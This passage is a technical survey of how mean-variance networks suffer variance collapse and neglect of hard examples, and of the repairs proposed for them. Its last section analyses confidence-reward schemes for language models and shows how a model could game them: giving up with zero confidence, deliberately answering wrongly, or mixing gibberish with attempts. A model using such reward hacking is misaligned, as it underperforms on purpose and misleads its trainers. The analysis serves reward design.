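If λ is greater than 2, the slope reaches zero before a reaches one half, and training that starts from the flat line stops there. At λ = 2.1, training stops at a = 0.39. If λ is less than 2, the slope is negative everywhere, so a rises all the way to 1, where the variance is zero and the loss has no lower limit. Reducing λ from 2.1 to 1.9 therefore raises the share of the variation that the mean fits from 39% to 100%, including the noise. With squared error on standardized data, the same change would raise it only from 19% to 21%.

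The difference comes from the logarithm, which makes the gain from each further improvement grow as the fit gets closer when the variance follows the residual. A quadratic penalty can keep the mean near the flat line, but it can't stop the mean from moving further once it is far enough away. This sketch ignores the penalty on the precision and treats signal and noise alike, so it does not determine where region S lies.

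### A theory without networks

To test whether the diagram depends on the kind of network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced both networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalized the steepness of those functions instead of the size of the parameters. They call this a field theory, after the methods in physics that describe quantities with a value at every point in space. The theory assumes the inputs have a continuous distribution and the functions are twice differentiable. It uses a single noisy set of targets instead of averaging over many possible ones.

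In the theory, the best mean and variance must meet two conditions at almost every input. Without regularization, the residual divided by the variance must equal zero, and the squared residual must equal the variance. The first condition requires a residual of zero. The second then requires a variance of zero, for which the Gaussian is undefined, so there is no solution.

With regularization, the conditions are too complicated to solve by hand. Wong-Toi and colleagues solved them numerically on a grid of 4,096 points for simulated data with one input. They compared these solutions with networks trained on simulated data and on real datasets about concrete, housing, a power plant and yachts. For the networks, they used 22 values of each regularization strength, or 484 combinations, and averaged six runs. The same regions appeared in roughly the same places, but the boundaries were sharper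 for the networks than for the theory. On the concrete data, networks with one or two hidden layers instead of three gave consistent results.

The agreement is only qualitative, and the theory is not accurate enough to choose settings for a real network. It also treats exact fits differently from real training. In a continuous distribution, a single input has no weight, so the mean can cross a target at that input without affecting the loss. In a finite training set, every point has some weight, and even a heavily regularized mean may pass exactly through one, for example when the mean is flat at zero and a target happens to be zero. Wong-Toi and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a solution always requires some regularization of the precision, however strongly the mean is regularized.

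### Searching along the diagonal

In the diagram, the line ρ = 1 − γ runs from the corner with strong regularization, nearly all of it on the mean, to the corner with weak regularization, nearly all of it on the precision. According to Wong-Toi and colleagues, this line should always cross region S, so one can search for good settings along it instead of over the whole square. With 22 values of each strength, that would reduce the number of settings from 484 to 22, although their own search tried more than 90 points on the line.

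On test data, the errors along the diagonal start high, drop sharply and then rise again, as expected if the line crosses S. But the low-error stretch is harder to find than it appears in the diagram. For their comparison with other methods, Wong-Toi and colleagues chose settings using two errors on the training data, the squared error of the mean and the squared gap between the predicted standard deviation and the actual size of the error. A network with a collapsed variance scores zero on both, because it fits the training points exactly and predicts no error.

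The test results suggest that the search selected such networks. On a simulated sine wave, both errors were 0.7968, which would be a coincidence unless the predicted standard deviation was zero. On the power plant data they were nearly equal, at 0.0350 and 0.0343, so the error bars there were probably also very narrow. On the housing data the error bars had not vanished, but the squared error of the mean was 1.22. Because the data were standardized, predicting the average price for every house would give an error of about 1. The diagonal may well cross the right region, but choosing a point on it seems to require data the network was not trained on.

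### Collapse in larger networks

Jordahn and colleagues found the same collapse in modern networks trained on molecules and face photographs. They measured the likelihood loss on test data twice: with the variances as trained, and after multiplying them all by one constant chosen on held-out data. This does not affect the predicted mean. If all variances are too small by a factor k, the average loss is higher by (k − 1 − log k)/2, which gives a rough idea of how narrow the error bars were:

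| Predicted quantity | Test loss as trained | After rescaling | Error bars too narrow by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy of molecules | 281 | −1.94 | 24 |
| Age in photographs | 27.4 | 3.37 | 7 |
| House prices in California | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

These results use the plain Gaussian likelihood loss and are averaged over several runs. The first two figures in the second column varied a lot between runs, so the factors are approximate. Seitzer and colleagues' β-NLL did not prevent the collapse. Its loss on the orbital energy was 62 before rescaling.

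The damage was small for house prices and the release years of songs, possibly because training stopped early. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that in both cases the mean reached its best held-out accuracy before the network could fit every training point. One of the ten molecular properties, the zero-point vibrational energy, was also largely unaffected.

Jordahn and colleagues found that collapsed variances often still ranked the test examples correctly by error, even when their scale was far off, which is why rescaling them by a single constant helped so much. On four closely related molecular energies, however, the variances were almost the same for every molecule, so rescaling could not recover a useful ranking.

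The molecular labels contain no measurement noise, so a variance near zero is correct for a training molecule that the network has fitted exactly. It is too small for a new molecule, where the predicted mean will still have errors. The training residuals contain no information about how large those errors will be.

Jordahn and colleagues question whether regularizing the mean is the right solution. They point to research showing that very large networks can keep improving their predictions for new data after fitting every training point. Regularizing the mean to protect the variance could therefore reduce accuracy. Their results also suggest that a flat mean is not inevitable, since the means of the molecular networks remained accurate under weight decay, a common form of regularization. But their networks computed the mean and variance from the same internal features, while Wong-Toi and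 colleagues used separate networks with separate penalties.

### Which output is freer to move

The variance follows the training residuals, so the error bars can end up too narrow or too wide depending on how closely the mean fits the training data. If the mean is flexible enough to fit the noise, the residuals are small and the network is overconfident about new data. If something keeps the mean from fitting well while the variance can still adapt, the residuals stay large and the variance grows to cover them. The network is then underconfident compared with what a better-fitted mean would allow, even if its error bars correctly describe its own poor predictions.

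Factors other than regularization can keep the predicted mean from fitting the data. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) suggests that a network too small to fit some regions can keep its loss low by raising the variance there. Even when the network is large enough, inverse-variance weighting can have the same effect by weakening the gradient on hard examples.

Both errors can occur in the same network. The likelihood loss constrains the variance only at the training points, so an unregularized variance can take extreme values between them. When Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks with β-NLL on the concrete data, the predicted mean had an average squared error of 15 on test data, but the squared gap between the predicted standard deviation and the actual error averaged 130,000. Only error bars that are far too wide can produce a gap that large. The results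 varied so much across the six runs that a few runs probably account for most of the average.

Variances that are too large early in training, while the mean still fits poorly, can shrink towards zero if a large network goes on to fit the same examples almost exactly.

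## Repairs for mean-variance training

A repair that keeps a network from neglecting hard examples may do nothing to prevent variance collapse. Different repairs change how much each example counts, which parameters each gradient updates, when and on what data the variance is trained, or the distribution or score used to define the loss.

### Changing the weights

In β-NLL, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance v:

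L = sg(v^β) × [½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)]

The user picks β between 0 and 1. The letters sg stand for stop-gradient, an instruction that treats a quantity as a constant, so that no training signal flows through it. The factor v^β therefore rescales both gradients and changes nothing else:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v^(1−β)

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v^(2−β))

Without the stop-gradient, the loss at β = 1 would be ½ v log v + ½ (y − μ)², and the predicted variance would settle at 1/e, about 0.37, for every example. With the stop-gradient, the average gradients are still zero only at the true mean and variance.

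Setting β to 0 gives the plain Gaussian likelihood loss. Setting it to 1 gives the mean the gradient μ − y, the same as under halved squared error. In between, if the variance has adjusted to match a residual r, the gradient for the mean has size |r|^(2β−1). For the earlier pair of examples with residuals of 0.01 and 1, this gives:

| β | Gradient, easy example | Gradient, hard example |
|---|---|---|
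| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

At β = 0.5, the loss divides each error by the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the two examples have equal influence on the fit. On the sine wave, where a fitted point could have 800 times the weight of an unfitted one, β = 0.5 would reduce that ratio to about 28.

Seitzer and colleagues found that β = 0.5 usually gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood. It cut the error by two thirds on the object-sliding task and by about 40% on the robot task, leaving both slightly below the error from training with squared error. The repair was less complete on the twelve standard datasets. β = 0 had the lowest error, or was statistically tied for it, on five of them, β = 0.5 on seven, β = 1 on nine, and squared error on all twelve.

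The β-NLL loss can improve accuracy but worsen the likelihood. In predicting distances in indoor photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the error by about 2% but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. The value of the loss is also a poor measure of progress, because changes in the predicted variances rescale it. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary likelihood and the error of the mean instead.

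β-NLL can slow variance collapse but doesn't stop it. For an example that the mean fits exactly, the gradient for log v is v^β/2 instead of ½. At a variance of 0.0001 and β = 0.5, that is 0.005, which still pushes the variance down. When Jordahn and colleagues measured test losses before any rescaling of the variances, β-NLL reduced the loss from 27 to 12 for ages in photographs. On two of the molecular energies it was slightly worse than the plain loss (30 against 29 and 31 against 28).

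### Changing the routes for the gradient

Even at β = 1, the gradient for the variance still changes the layers that both outputs share. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, closed that route as well. In their design, shared layers turn the input into features, and two small "heads" compute the mean and the variance from them. The loss is

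½ (y − μ)² + ½ log v + (y − sg(μ))² / (2v)

with a further stop-gradient between the shared features and the variance head. The squared error trains the mean head and the shared layers, while the other two terms train only the variance head. From the same random seed, the mean receives exactly the same updates as in a network with no variance head at all, so its predictions are identical.

Stirn and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets, and also tried each of its two changes alone. These are the errors on the two datasets where the plain likelihood loss fell furthest behind squared error, with the targets scaled so that always predicting the average would give an error of about 1:

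| Training | Ship engine | Yachts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no variance | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Plain likelihood loss | 0.533 | 0.657 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Squared-error gradient for the mean only | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| Shielded shared layers only | 0.581 | 0.454 |
| Faithful method (both changes) | 0.025 | 0.023 |

Keeping the variance's gradient out of the shared layers barely helps if the mean's gradient is still weighted by the inverse variance. Training the mean with the squared-error gradient helps much more, but the variance's gradient can still disrupt the shared features. β-NLL with β = 1 did much better than this change alone, probably because it also multiplies the variance's gradient by the predicted variance v, which makes that gradient small wherever v is small.

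Another of their tests used 500 points, two of them far from the rest. The model trained with the plain loss missed one of the isolated points by a wide margin and predicted a high variance there instead. This problem did not fully disappear at β = 0.5, but the faithful method and β = 1 fitted both points.

The guarantee also prevents the mean from becoming more accurate than under squared error, even where down-weighting noisy examples would help. On repeated measurements of how well the gene-silencing tool CRISPR-Cas13 works, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had an error of 0.286, compared with 0.294 for both squared error and the faithful method.

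The method also does not prevent collapse, because the variance is still fitted to the training residuals. On Boston house prices, its held-out log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −2.0 for the plain loss, although its mean was more accurate.

*CAAL*, the system for choosing which atmospheric data to label, trains the mean on squared error but lets the variance loss reach the shared layers with a weight of 0.1. This is meant to keep the mean stable while still letting the features pick up patterns in the noise.

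### Changing the order and the data

One can also train the mean first and the variance afterwards. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, trained the mean, then froze it and fitted the variance on held-out data, and finally trained both together.

The held-out data guard against collapse because the mean was not fitted to those points. The joint phase restores inverse-variance weighting, which Nix and Weigend believed improves predictions on new data. By that stage the mean should already fit reasonably well, so the variances are a better guide to noise than they were at the start. Nix and Weigend also used variance inflation to find where the model itself was wrong, in laser measurements whose only noise was a known rounding error.

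Stirn and colleagues object that someone has to decide when the mean has converged, and that stopping too early can spoil the result. Separate networks for the mean and variance also have to learn many of the same features twice.

In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) start with a warm-up for the mean, then alternate between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed. They do this because a single observation cannot determine both. If a training batch contains only one day from the weather station, at 23 °C, the best-fitting mean is 23, which leaves no residual for estimating the variance. If the mean is already fixed at 20, the same day gives a squared residual of 9.

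Alternation alone does little about either failure. The gradient for the mean is still divided by v, and the variance at a point still goes to zero if the fixed mean fits that point exactly. In tests on four datasets, Detlefsen and colleagues found that two of their other changes mattered most. One replaces the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution. The other fills each training batch with groups of neighbouring examples, so that each variance is fitted to several residuals from similar inputs, and reweights the examples to correct for the uneven sampling. The time needed to find the neighbours grows with the square of the dataset's size.

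With all the changes combined, the network had the best test likelihood on ten of thirteen datasets, compared with methods that included ensembles of five or more networks. It also had the smallest error in predicted variance on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where the spread across years gives a reference value for the variance. Ensembles did almost as well, while the standard mean-variance network severely underestimated the uncertainty.

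Jordahn and colleagues use the first two of Nix and Weigend's phases and drop the joint one. They train a modern network on squared error alone, freeze it, and fit a linear variance head on held-out data with the likelihood loss. The head takes a weighted sum of the network's features and makes the result positive. The procedure addresses both failures, because the variance never affects the mean and the head is fitted only to errors on examples outside the network's training set. It also works with a network that someone else has trained.

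The method requires held-out data, but not much. For one molecular energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for it to beat networks that had learned both outputs together and used the same held-out data to rescale their variances. A more flexible variance head can overfit even the held-out data. For another energy, a small neural network used as the head had a test loss of 6.3 under weak regularization, compared with −3.5 for Jordahn and colleagues' linear heads.

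### Features that lack what the variance needs

Freezing the network, or shielding its shared layers from the variance head's gradients, can leave the variance head without information it needs. Suppose air pressure determines a station's average temperature, while wind direction determines only how much the temperature varies. Training on squared error does not push the network to keep wind direction in its features, and if the features lose it, a variance head that takes only those features as input cannot recover it.

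Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by rotating images of handwritten digits by random angles and training networks to predict the angle from the image. They added noise to the target angles, with a standard deviation that rose from 1 degree for images of a zero to 100 degrees for images of a nine. A network therefore has to recognize the digit to predict the variance, although it needs only the rotation to predict the mean.

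After training, a linear classifier could identify the digit from the last layer's features 52% of the time for a network trained without an input-dependent variance and 51% for the faithful method. Accuracy was 72% for β-NLL at 0.5 and 77% for the paper's own method. Letting the variance influence the shared layers evidently has benefits as well as risks.

Jordahn and colleagues reduce the problem by connecting variance heads to the network's intermediate layers, which may retain information that the last layer has lost or transformed. In their tests, linear heads on the last layer did worse than those on the best intermediate layer. Replacing the last layer's linear head with a small neural network closed the gap completely on ten of thirteen tasks and partly on another. In most cases, the last layer still contained the information, but in a form that a linear head could not use. The small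 network worked only with well-chosen regularization, so using intermediate layers is more practical.

A binary classifier is less exposed to this problem because one output provides both the prediction and the confidence. If that output varies smoothly, it has to pass through intermediate probabilities between a confident yes and a confident no. Mean-variance networks have separate outputs for the prediction and the uncertainty, so the mean can change without the predicted uncertainty rising.

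### Changing the distribution

A Student-t distribution resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, so large errors are less improbable under it. One gets it by averaging Gaussians over many possible variances instead of committing to one. With a scale s and a setting ν that makes the tails heavier when it is small, the loss is, apart from terms that depend only on ν,

log s + ½ (ν + 1) log(1 + (y − μ)² / (νs²))

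The squared error is now inside a logarithm, so the loss penalizes overconfidence much less. In the earlier example, a prediction of 21 °C with a variance of 0.0001 had a Gaussian loss of about 20,000 when the temperature turned out to be 19 °C. With the same scale and ν = 4, the Student-t loss is about 18. But the loss for an exactly fitted point still falls without limit as s shrinks, so the heavier tails make collapse less harmful without removing its cause.

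They don't cure neglect either. For a single residual r, the best scale is |r|, and the gradient for the mean then has size 1/|r|, exactly as with the Gaussian. Seitzer and colleagues' results fit this calculation. On the twelve standard datasets, the Student-t network had the best or a tied likelihood on ten, compared with three for the plain Gaussian loss, but the best or a tied error on only five, the same number as the plain loss. On the physical tasks, it had the highest likelihood of the three losses below but was less accurate than β-NLL:

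| Loss | Sliding: error | Sliding: log-likelihood | Robot: error | Robot: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.0192 | 8.0 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.3 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.3 | 0.00117 | 30.4 |

A Bayesian prior on the variance can discourage both very small and very large values, which in principle addresses both failures. Seitzer and colleagues tested several versions of such a method, which Stirn and Knowles had proposed in 2020. One version had or tied for the best error on nine of the standard datasets and the best likelihood on eight. On the object-sliding task, however, its error was 0.0280, worse than that of the plain loss. Another version had the lowest error on that task, 0.0039, but a log-likelihood of only 3.8. These methods are also harder to implement and need random samples to evaluate the prior, and one version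 roughly doubled the training time.

Immer and colleagues keep the Gaussian but change what the network outputs. Instead of μ and v, it predicts the "natural parameters" μ/v and −1/(2v). The gradients of the likelihood loss for these two outputs are

μ − y and v + μ² − y²

and neither contains a division by the variance. The loss is also convex in the two outputs together, so for given data it has no false minima in terms of them, although it can still have some in terms of the network's parameters. The outputs remain linked, because the mean is now the product of μ/v and v. If the network changes its estimate of v alone, the predicted mean moves too. And where the noise is very low, μ/v has to be huge: 10,000 for a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.0001.

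Changing the outputs does not stop collapse. When Jordahn and colleagues trained networks this way, the test loss for the orbital energy was 264 before rescaling, almost as bad as the 281 from training with the plain loss. Immer and colleagues' full method also includes Bayesian regularization, which is meant to prevent overfitting. It estimates from the training data how strongly to regularize each layer and averages predictions over plausible network parameters. *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) describes a related approach that trains a variance network alongside a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own parameters. The paper reports that this improves mean predictions.

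### Changing the score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Rasp and Lerch used for German temperature forecasts, replaces the logarithmic score altogether. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. The gradient for the mean is 1 − 2Φ(z), which always lies between −1 and 1. If the standard deviations match the residuals of 0.01 and 1, both gradients have size 0.68. CRPS therefore balances easy and hard examples in the same way as β-NLL at 0.5, without an extra setting.

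For an exactly fitted point, the score is about 0.23σ. A standard deviation of zero is still optimal, but the score cannot fall below zero, and each tenfold cut in σ lowers it by only a tenth as much as the one before, whereas each such cut lowers the Gaussian likelihood loss by 2.30.

The drawback of CRPS is that it penalizes overconfidence only mildly. For the 19 °C day, a prediction of 21 °C with almost no uncertainty scores 2.0, compared with 0.7 for a prediction of 20 °C with a variance of 5. Under the Gaussian likelihood loss, the same two predictions scored 20,000 and 0.9. These properties follow from the formula, but neither Seitzer and colleagues nor Jordahn and colleagues included CRPS in their experiments, so how well it prevents neglect in practice is less certain.

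### Which repair for which failure

| Repair | Neglect of hard examples | Variance collapse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-NLL | Reduces it | May slow it | An extra setting, sometimes lower likelihood |
| Faithful method | Prevents it | No | Features may lack what the variance needs |
| Phased training with held-out data | Prevents it until the joint phase | Prevents it until the joint phase | Held-out data, timing of the phases |
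| Alternating training | No | No | Length of the warm-up |
| Post-hoc variance heads | Prevents it | Prevents it | Held-out data, possibly unsuitable features |
| Student-t | No | Softens the consequences | Less accurate than β-NLL in most tests |
| Prior on the variance | Can reduce it | Can prevent it | Choice of prior, computation |
| Natural parameters | May reduce it | Only with regularization | Mean and variance remain linked |
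| CRPS | Should reduce it | Weakens the incentive | Mild penalty for overconfidence |

One can also combine repairs, for example by training with β-NLL to protect the accuracy of the mean and then rescaling the variances on held-out data to correct their overall size.

### The 2026 comparison

Jordahn and colleagues rescaled the variances of all the jointly trained networks in this way before comparing the methods. These are the resulting likelihood losses on test data for six of their thirteen tasks, where lower is better:

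| Predicted quantity | Constant variance | Plain likelihood | β-NLL | Natural parameters | Faithful | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability of molecules | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −1.29 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.91 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.98 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age in photographs | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
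| House prices in California | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year of songs | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The post-hoc heads had the lowest loss on ten of the thirteen tasks. Their lead over the next-best method was 0.05 or less on five of those ten, and it was large (0.26 to 0.52) only on the four molecular energies where the jointly trained variances were nearly constant and rescaling could not help.

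β-NLL won the other three tasks: polarizability, house prices and release years. It also had the lowest average error, or tied for it, on nine of the thirteen, perhaps partly because Jordahn and colleagues chose β separately for each task using held-out data. The plain likelihood loss beat the post-hoc heads on polarizability too. That result says little about variance heads, however, because the squared-error networks underneath them had an unusually large and variable error on this task. The faithful method should produce the same mean predictions as squared error, yet its error was 0.050 instead of 0.077, so one bad training run is a likely explanation.

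Part of the post-hoc method's lead may also come from the shape of its predictions. Jordahn and colleagues fit a separate variance head to each layer and average the resulting Gaussians, which have the same mean but different widths. The average has heavy tails, like a Student-t distribution, whereas the competing methods predict a single Gaussian. When Jordahn and colleagues used one Gaussian based on all the layers, the loss for the orbital energy was −1.94, the same as with plain likelihood training. For the internal energy it was −3.22, still clearly better than any jointly trained network. The heads therefore seem to offer a real advantage where joint training produced nearly constant variances, and to perform about as well as joint training otherwise.

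The faithful method did surprisingly badly, with a higher loss than a constant variance on seven of the thirteen tasks, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Stirn and colleagues had found its variances the best calibrated, or tied for best, on eight of their eleven datasets, but their ranking excluded any method whose mean was significantly less accurate. The type of network probably also matters. The faithful method did well on house prices and release years but poorly on the molecules and photographs, where the networks eventually fit the training data almost exactly. Its variance head takes only the last layer as input, which was often the least useful layer for the post-hoc heads.

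The ranking depends on the measure. Jordahn and colleagues also scored the methods' prediction intervals, which should be narrow but still contain the true value. On this measure, the single Gaussian based on all layers came first on average, followed by β-NLL and then the averaged Gaussians. Plain likelihood training was well behind.

The post-hoc heads are most useful when retraining is not an option. Jordahn and colleagues added them to two existing chemistry models, each trained on at least 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out molecules. Once the models' features were stored, fitting the heads took about an hour on one processor core. Replacing a constant variance with the averaged Gaussians reduced the loss from 0.29 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other. Averaging was essential for the first model, where a single Gaussian based on all layers gave a loss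 of 2.07 that varied greatly between data samples.

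## When a confidence reward pays for wrong answers

A mean-variance network that predicts temperature cannot change the actual temperature. The Gaussian likelihood loss can slow the learning of the mean almost to a halt, but predicting a less accurate mean never lowers the loss.

A language model has more control, because it chooses the answer it rates. Even when it can't give a right answer, it can nearly always give a wrong one, for instance by writing gibberish or "I don't know". An automatic check usually counts these as wrong, so if the model also states a confidence of 0, its confidence is perfectly accurate. Whether this earns more than an honest attempt depends on the reward.

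### The reward of a calibrated model

Tan and colleagues describe a reward scheme by two functions of the stated confidence c. A correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

When f and g come from a proper scoring rule, this is highest at c = p. Putting p in place of c gives the calibrated expected reward, which is the average reward of a model that is right with probability p and says so:

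G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

A model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports a confidence of 0 earns G(0), while an honest attempt earns G(p). The deliberate wrong answer therefore earns more when G(0) > G(p).

Take the Brier score alone. It is a penalty, so as a reward it needs a minus sign: f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Then

G(p) = −p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, and negative in between. A model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence therefore earns as much as one that is always right and reports 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence earns −0.09, which is less than either.

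A calibrated model's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that is right with probability p. The score therefore measures only how predictable the outcome is, and an answer certain to be wrong scores as well as one certain to be right. In regression, noise variance plays the same role, but the network can't choose it.

### How much weight the Brier score can carry

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for being right. With a correctness reward of 1 and a weight of k on the Brier score, f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc², so

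G(p) = p − kp(1 − p)

At k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. At k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative for p between 0 and 1/2. For a model with a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward is then −0.08 for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up. For any k above 1, an honest attempt breaks even at p = 1 − 1/k.

The logarithmic score with a weight of 1 has f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), which gives

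G(p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here the break-even point is about 0.65, so giving up pays even on questions that the model would get right 60% of the time.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
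| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns fall before they rise, with their lowest points at p = 1/4 for k = 2 and at about p = 0.27 for the logarithmic score. Below that point, even a slight loss of accuracy increases the reward. Between the lowest point and the break-even point, small improvements in accuracy increase the reward, but giving up altogether increases it more. A model in this range might keep improving if none of its sampled responses gave up, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that occurs.

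### What RLCR guarantees

RLCR uses k = 1. Damani and colleagues prove that, with this value, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with calibrated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

Both parts follow from rewriting the expected reward:

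p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term vanishes when c equals p, and the first grows with p. An answer with a 25% chance of being right then earns 0.06, and one with a 10% chance earns 0.01. With k = 2, they would earn −0.125 and −0.08, so the reward would be higher for the answer less likely to be right, and higher still for giving up.

The theorem identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Its second part also compares only calibrated responses. An attempt at confidence c has an expected reward of c(2p − c), which is negative when c is more than twice p, the true chance of being right. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 0.9 has an expected reward of −0.09. Giving up would raise this to 0, and honestly stating 0.4 would raise it to 0.16. Honesty is the larger improvement, but an overconfident model early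 in training could gain from either change.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, object that under RLCR a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when the model reports a confidence of 0. They call this a "safe failure" loophole. In theory, a calibrated attempt with any chance of success closes the loophole because it earns more than 0 on average. But with a 10% chance of success it earns only 0.01 more, which gives the model little incentive to try.

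One proposed alternative is to lower k to 1/3, which also gives overconfident models some protection. A model that always states a confidence of 1 then does better by trying than by giving up if it is right more than a quarter of the time. Under RLCR, it has to be right more than half the time.

Their other alternative gives a reward of 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one, so every right answer gets at least 1 and no wrong answer gets more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, then G(p) = p + βp². This is equivalent to a correctness reward of 1 + β with a Brier weight of β, so the Brier weight is always smaller relative to the correctness reward than in RLCR. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the scheme is not proper. For example, when β₁ is twice β₂, a model that is right half the time would maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of 2/3.

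### A test for any scheme

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) restates the classical result that a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function, one whose slope never decreases. For a right-or-wrong outcome, that function is G. A rule can therefore be proper even if G falls and then rises, as it does when the Brier score is used by itself. To remove the incentive to give up, G must never fall.

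The slope of G at p is f(p) − g(p), because if the model becomes right slightly more often, each additional right answer earns f(p) instead of g(p). The best confidence also shifts slightly, but near the optimum this barely changes the reward. The slope never decreases, so if it isn't negative when p is close to 0, it isn't negative for any larger p.

Tan and colleagues proved in July 2026 that a scheme encourages both calibration and best effort if it is proper and if, as confidence c approaches 0, the reward for a right answer, f(c), is at least the reward for a wrong one, g(c). For the weighted Brier scheme, this means 1 − k ≥ 0, so k can be at most 1. The logarithmic score fails at any positive weight, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches 0. Plain RLVR, with f = 1 and g = 0, passes only in a weak sense, because it never rewards a deliberate error but doesn't reward honest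 confidence either.

In an appendix, Damani and colleagues had already derived a condition equivalent to f(c) ≥ g(c). Their reward is a constant λ for a correct answer minus a proper penalty, and they require that, at every confidence, the penalty for a right answer exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. Any proper scheme can be written in this form, because adding a constant to f doesn't change which confidence is best. That includes the schemes of Tan and colleagues, who present their framework as more general because the bonus for being right can vary with confidence. Tan and colleagues' result is still easier to use, since it requires a check only at the lowest confidence.

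They also show how a model could exploit a scheme in which G sometimes falls as the probability of being right rises. Suppose the model could be right with probability c, but some lower probability p has a higher G. The model tries to answer correctly in a fraction p/c of cases, writes gibberish in the rest, and states p every time. It is then right with probability (p/c) × c = p, so its confidence is calibrated and it earns G(p).

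With k = 2 and a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average. If the model tries only one time in eight, outputs gibberish the rest of the time, and always states a confidence of 0.05, it earns −0.045. This shows that the scheme is exploitable, but mixing honest attempts with gibberish is never the best strategy. The expected reward is a convex function of how often the model tries, so it is highest when the model either always tries or always gives up. Here, always giving up is best and earns 0.

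With k = 2, a model gains by giving up on questions where its chance of answering correctly is below 1/2 and trying on the rest. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective confidence reward hacking could escape notice because overall accuracy might still rise during training. In some of their experiments, the hardest questions had the largest relative drop in accuracy.

### Why a bounded score can still fail

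Damani and colleagues say that a similar guarantee holds for any bounded proper scoring rule, but it also depends on how heavily the score is weighted relative to the correctness reward. For any bounded score, a large enough correctness reward preserves the guarantee, but a given reward may be too small. The Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, yet doubling its weight, or halving the correctness reward, can give a model a higher expected reward for giving up than for trying to answer correctly.

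A score also doesn't have to be bounded. Consider the scheme

f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c)

The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. But at a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0. A calibrated model has no reason to give up, because its expected reward, G(p) = p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), rises from 0 as its probability p of being right increases.

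The logarithmic score fails because it severely penalizes right answers given with low confidence. With a weight of 1, a right answer at a confidence of 0.01 earns 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, while a wrong answer at the same confidence earns −0.01. A model can therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose than by trying its best. Severe penalties for confident errors alone need not create this incentive.

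One can therefore rescue the logarithmic score by clipping it, which means treating every confidence below some floor ε as if it were ε. The penalty for a hesitant right answer then has a limit. A right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one at the floor if

1 + k ln ε ≥ k ln(1 − ε)

which means that k can be at most 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε):

| Lowest confidence | Largest safe weight on the logarithmic score |
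|---|---|
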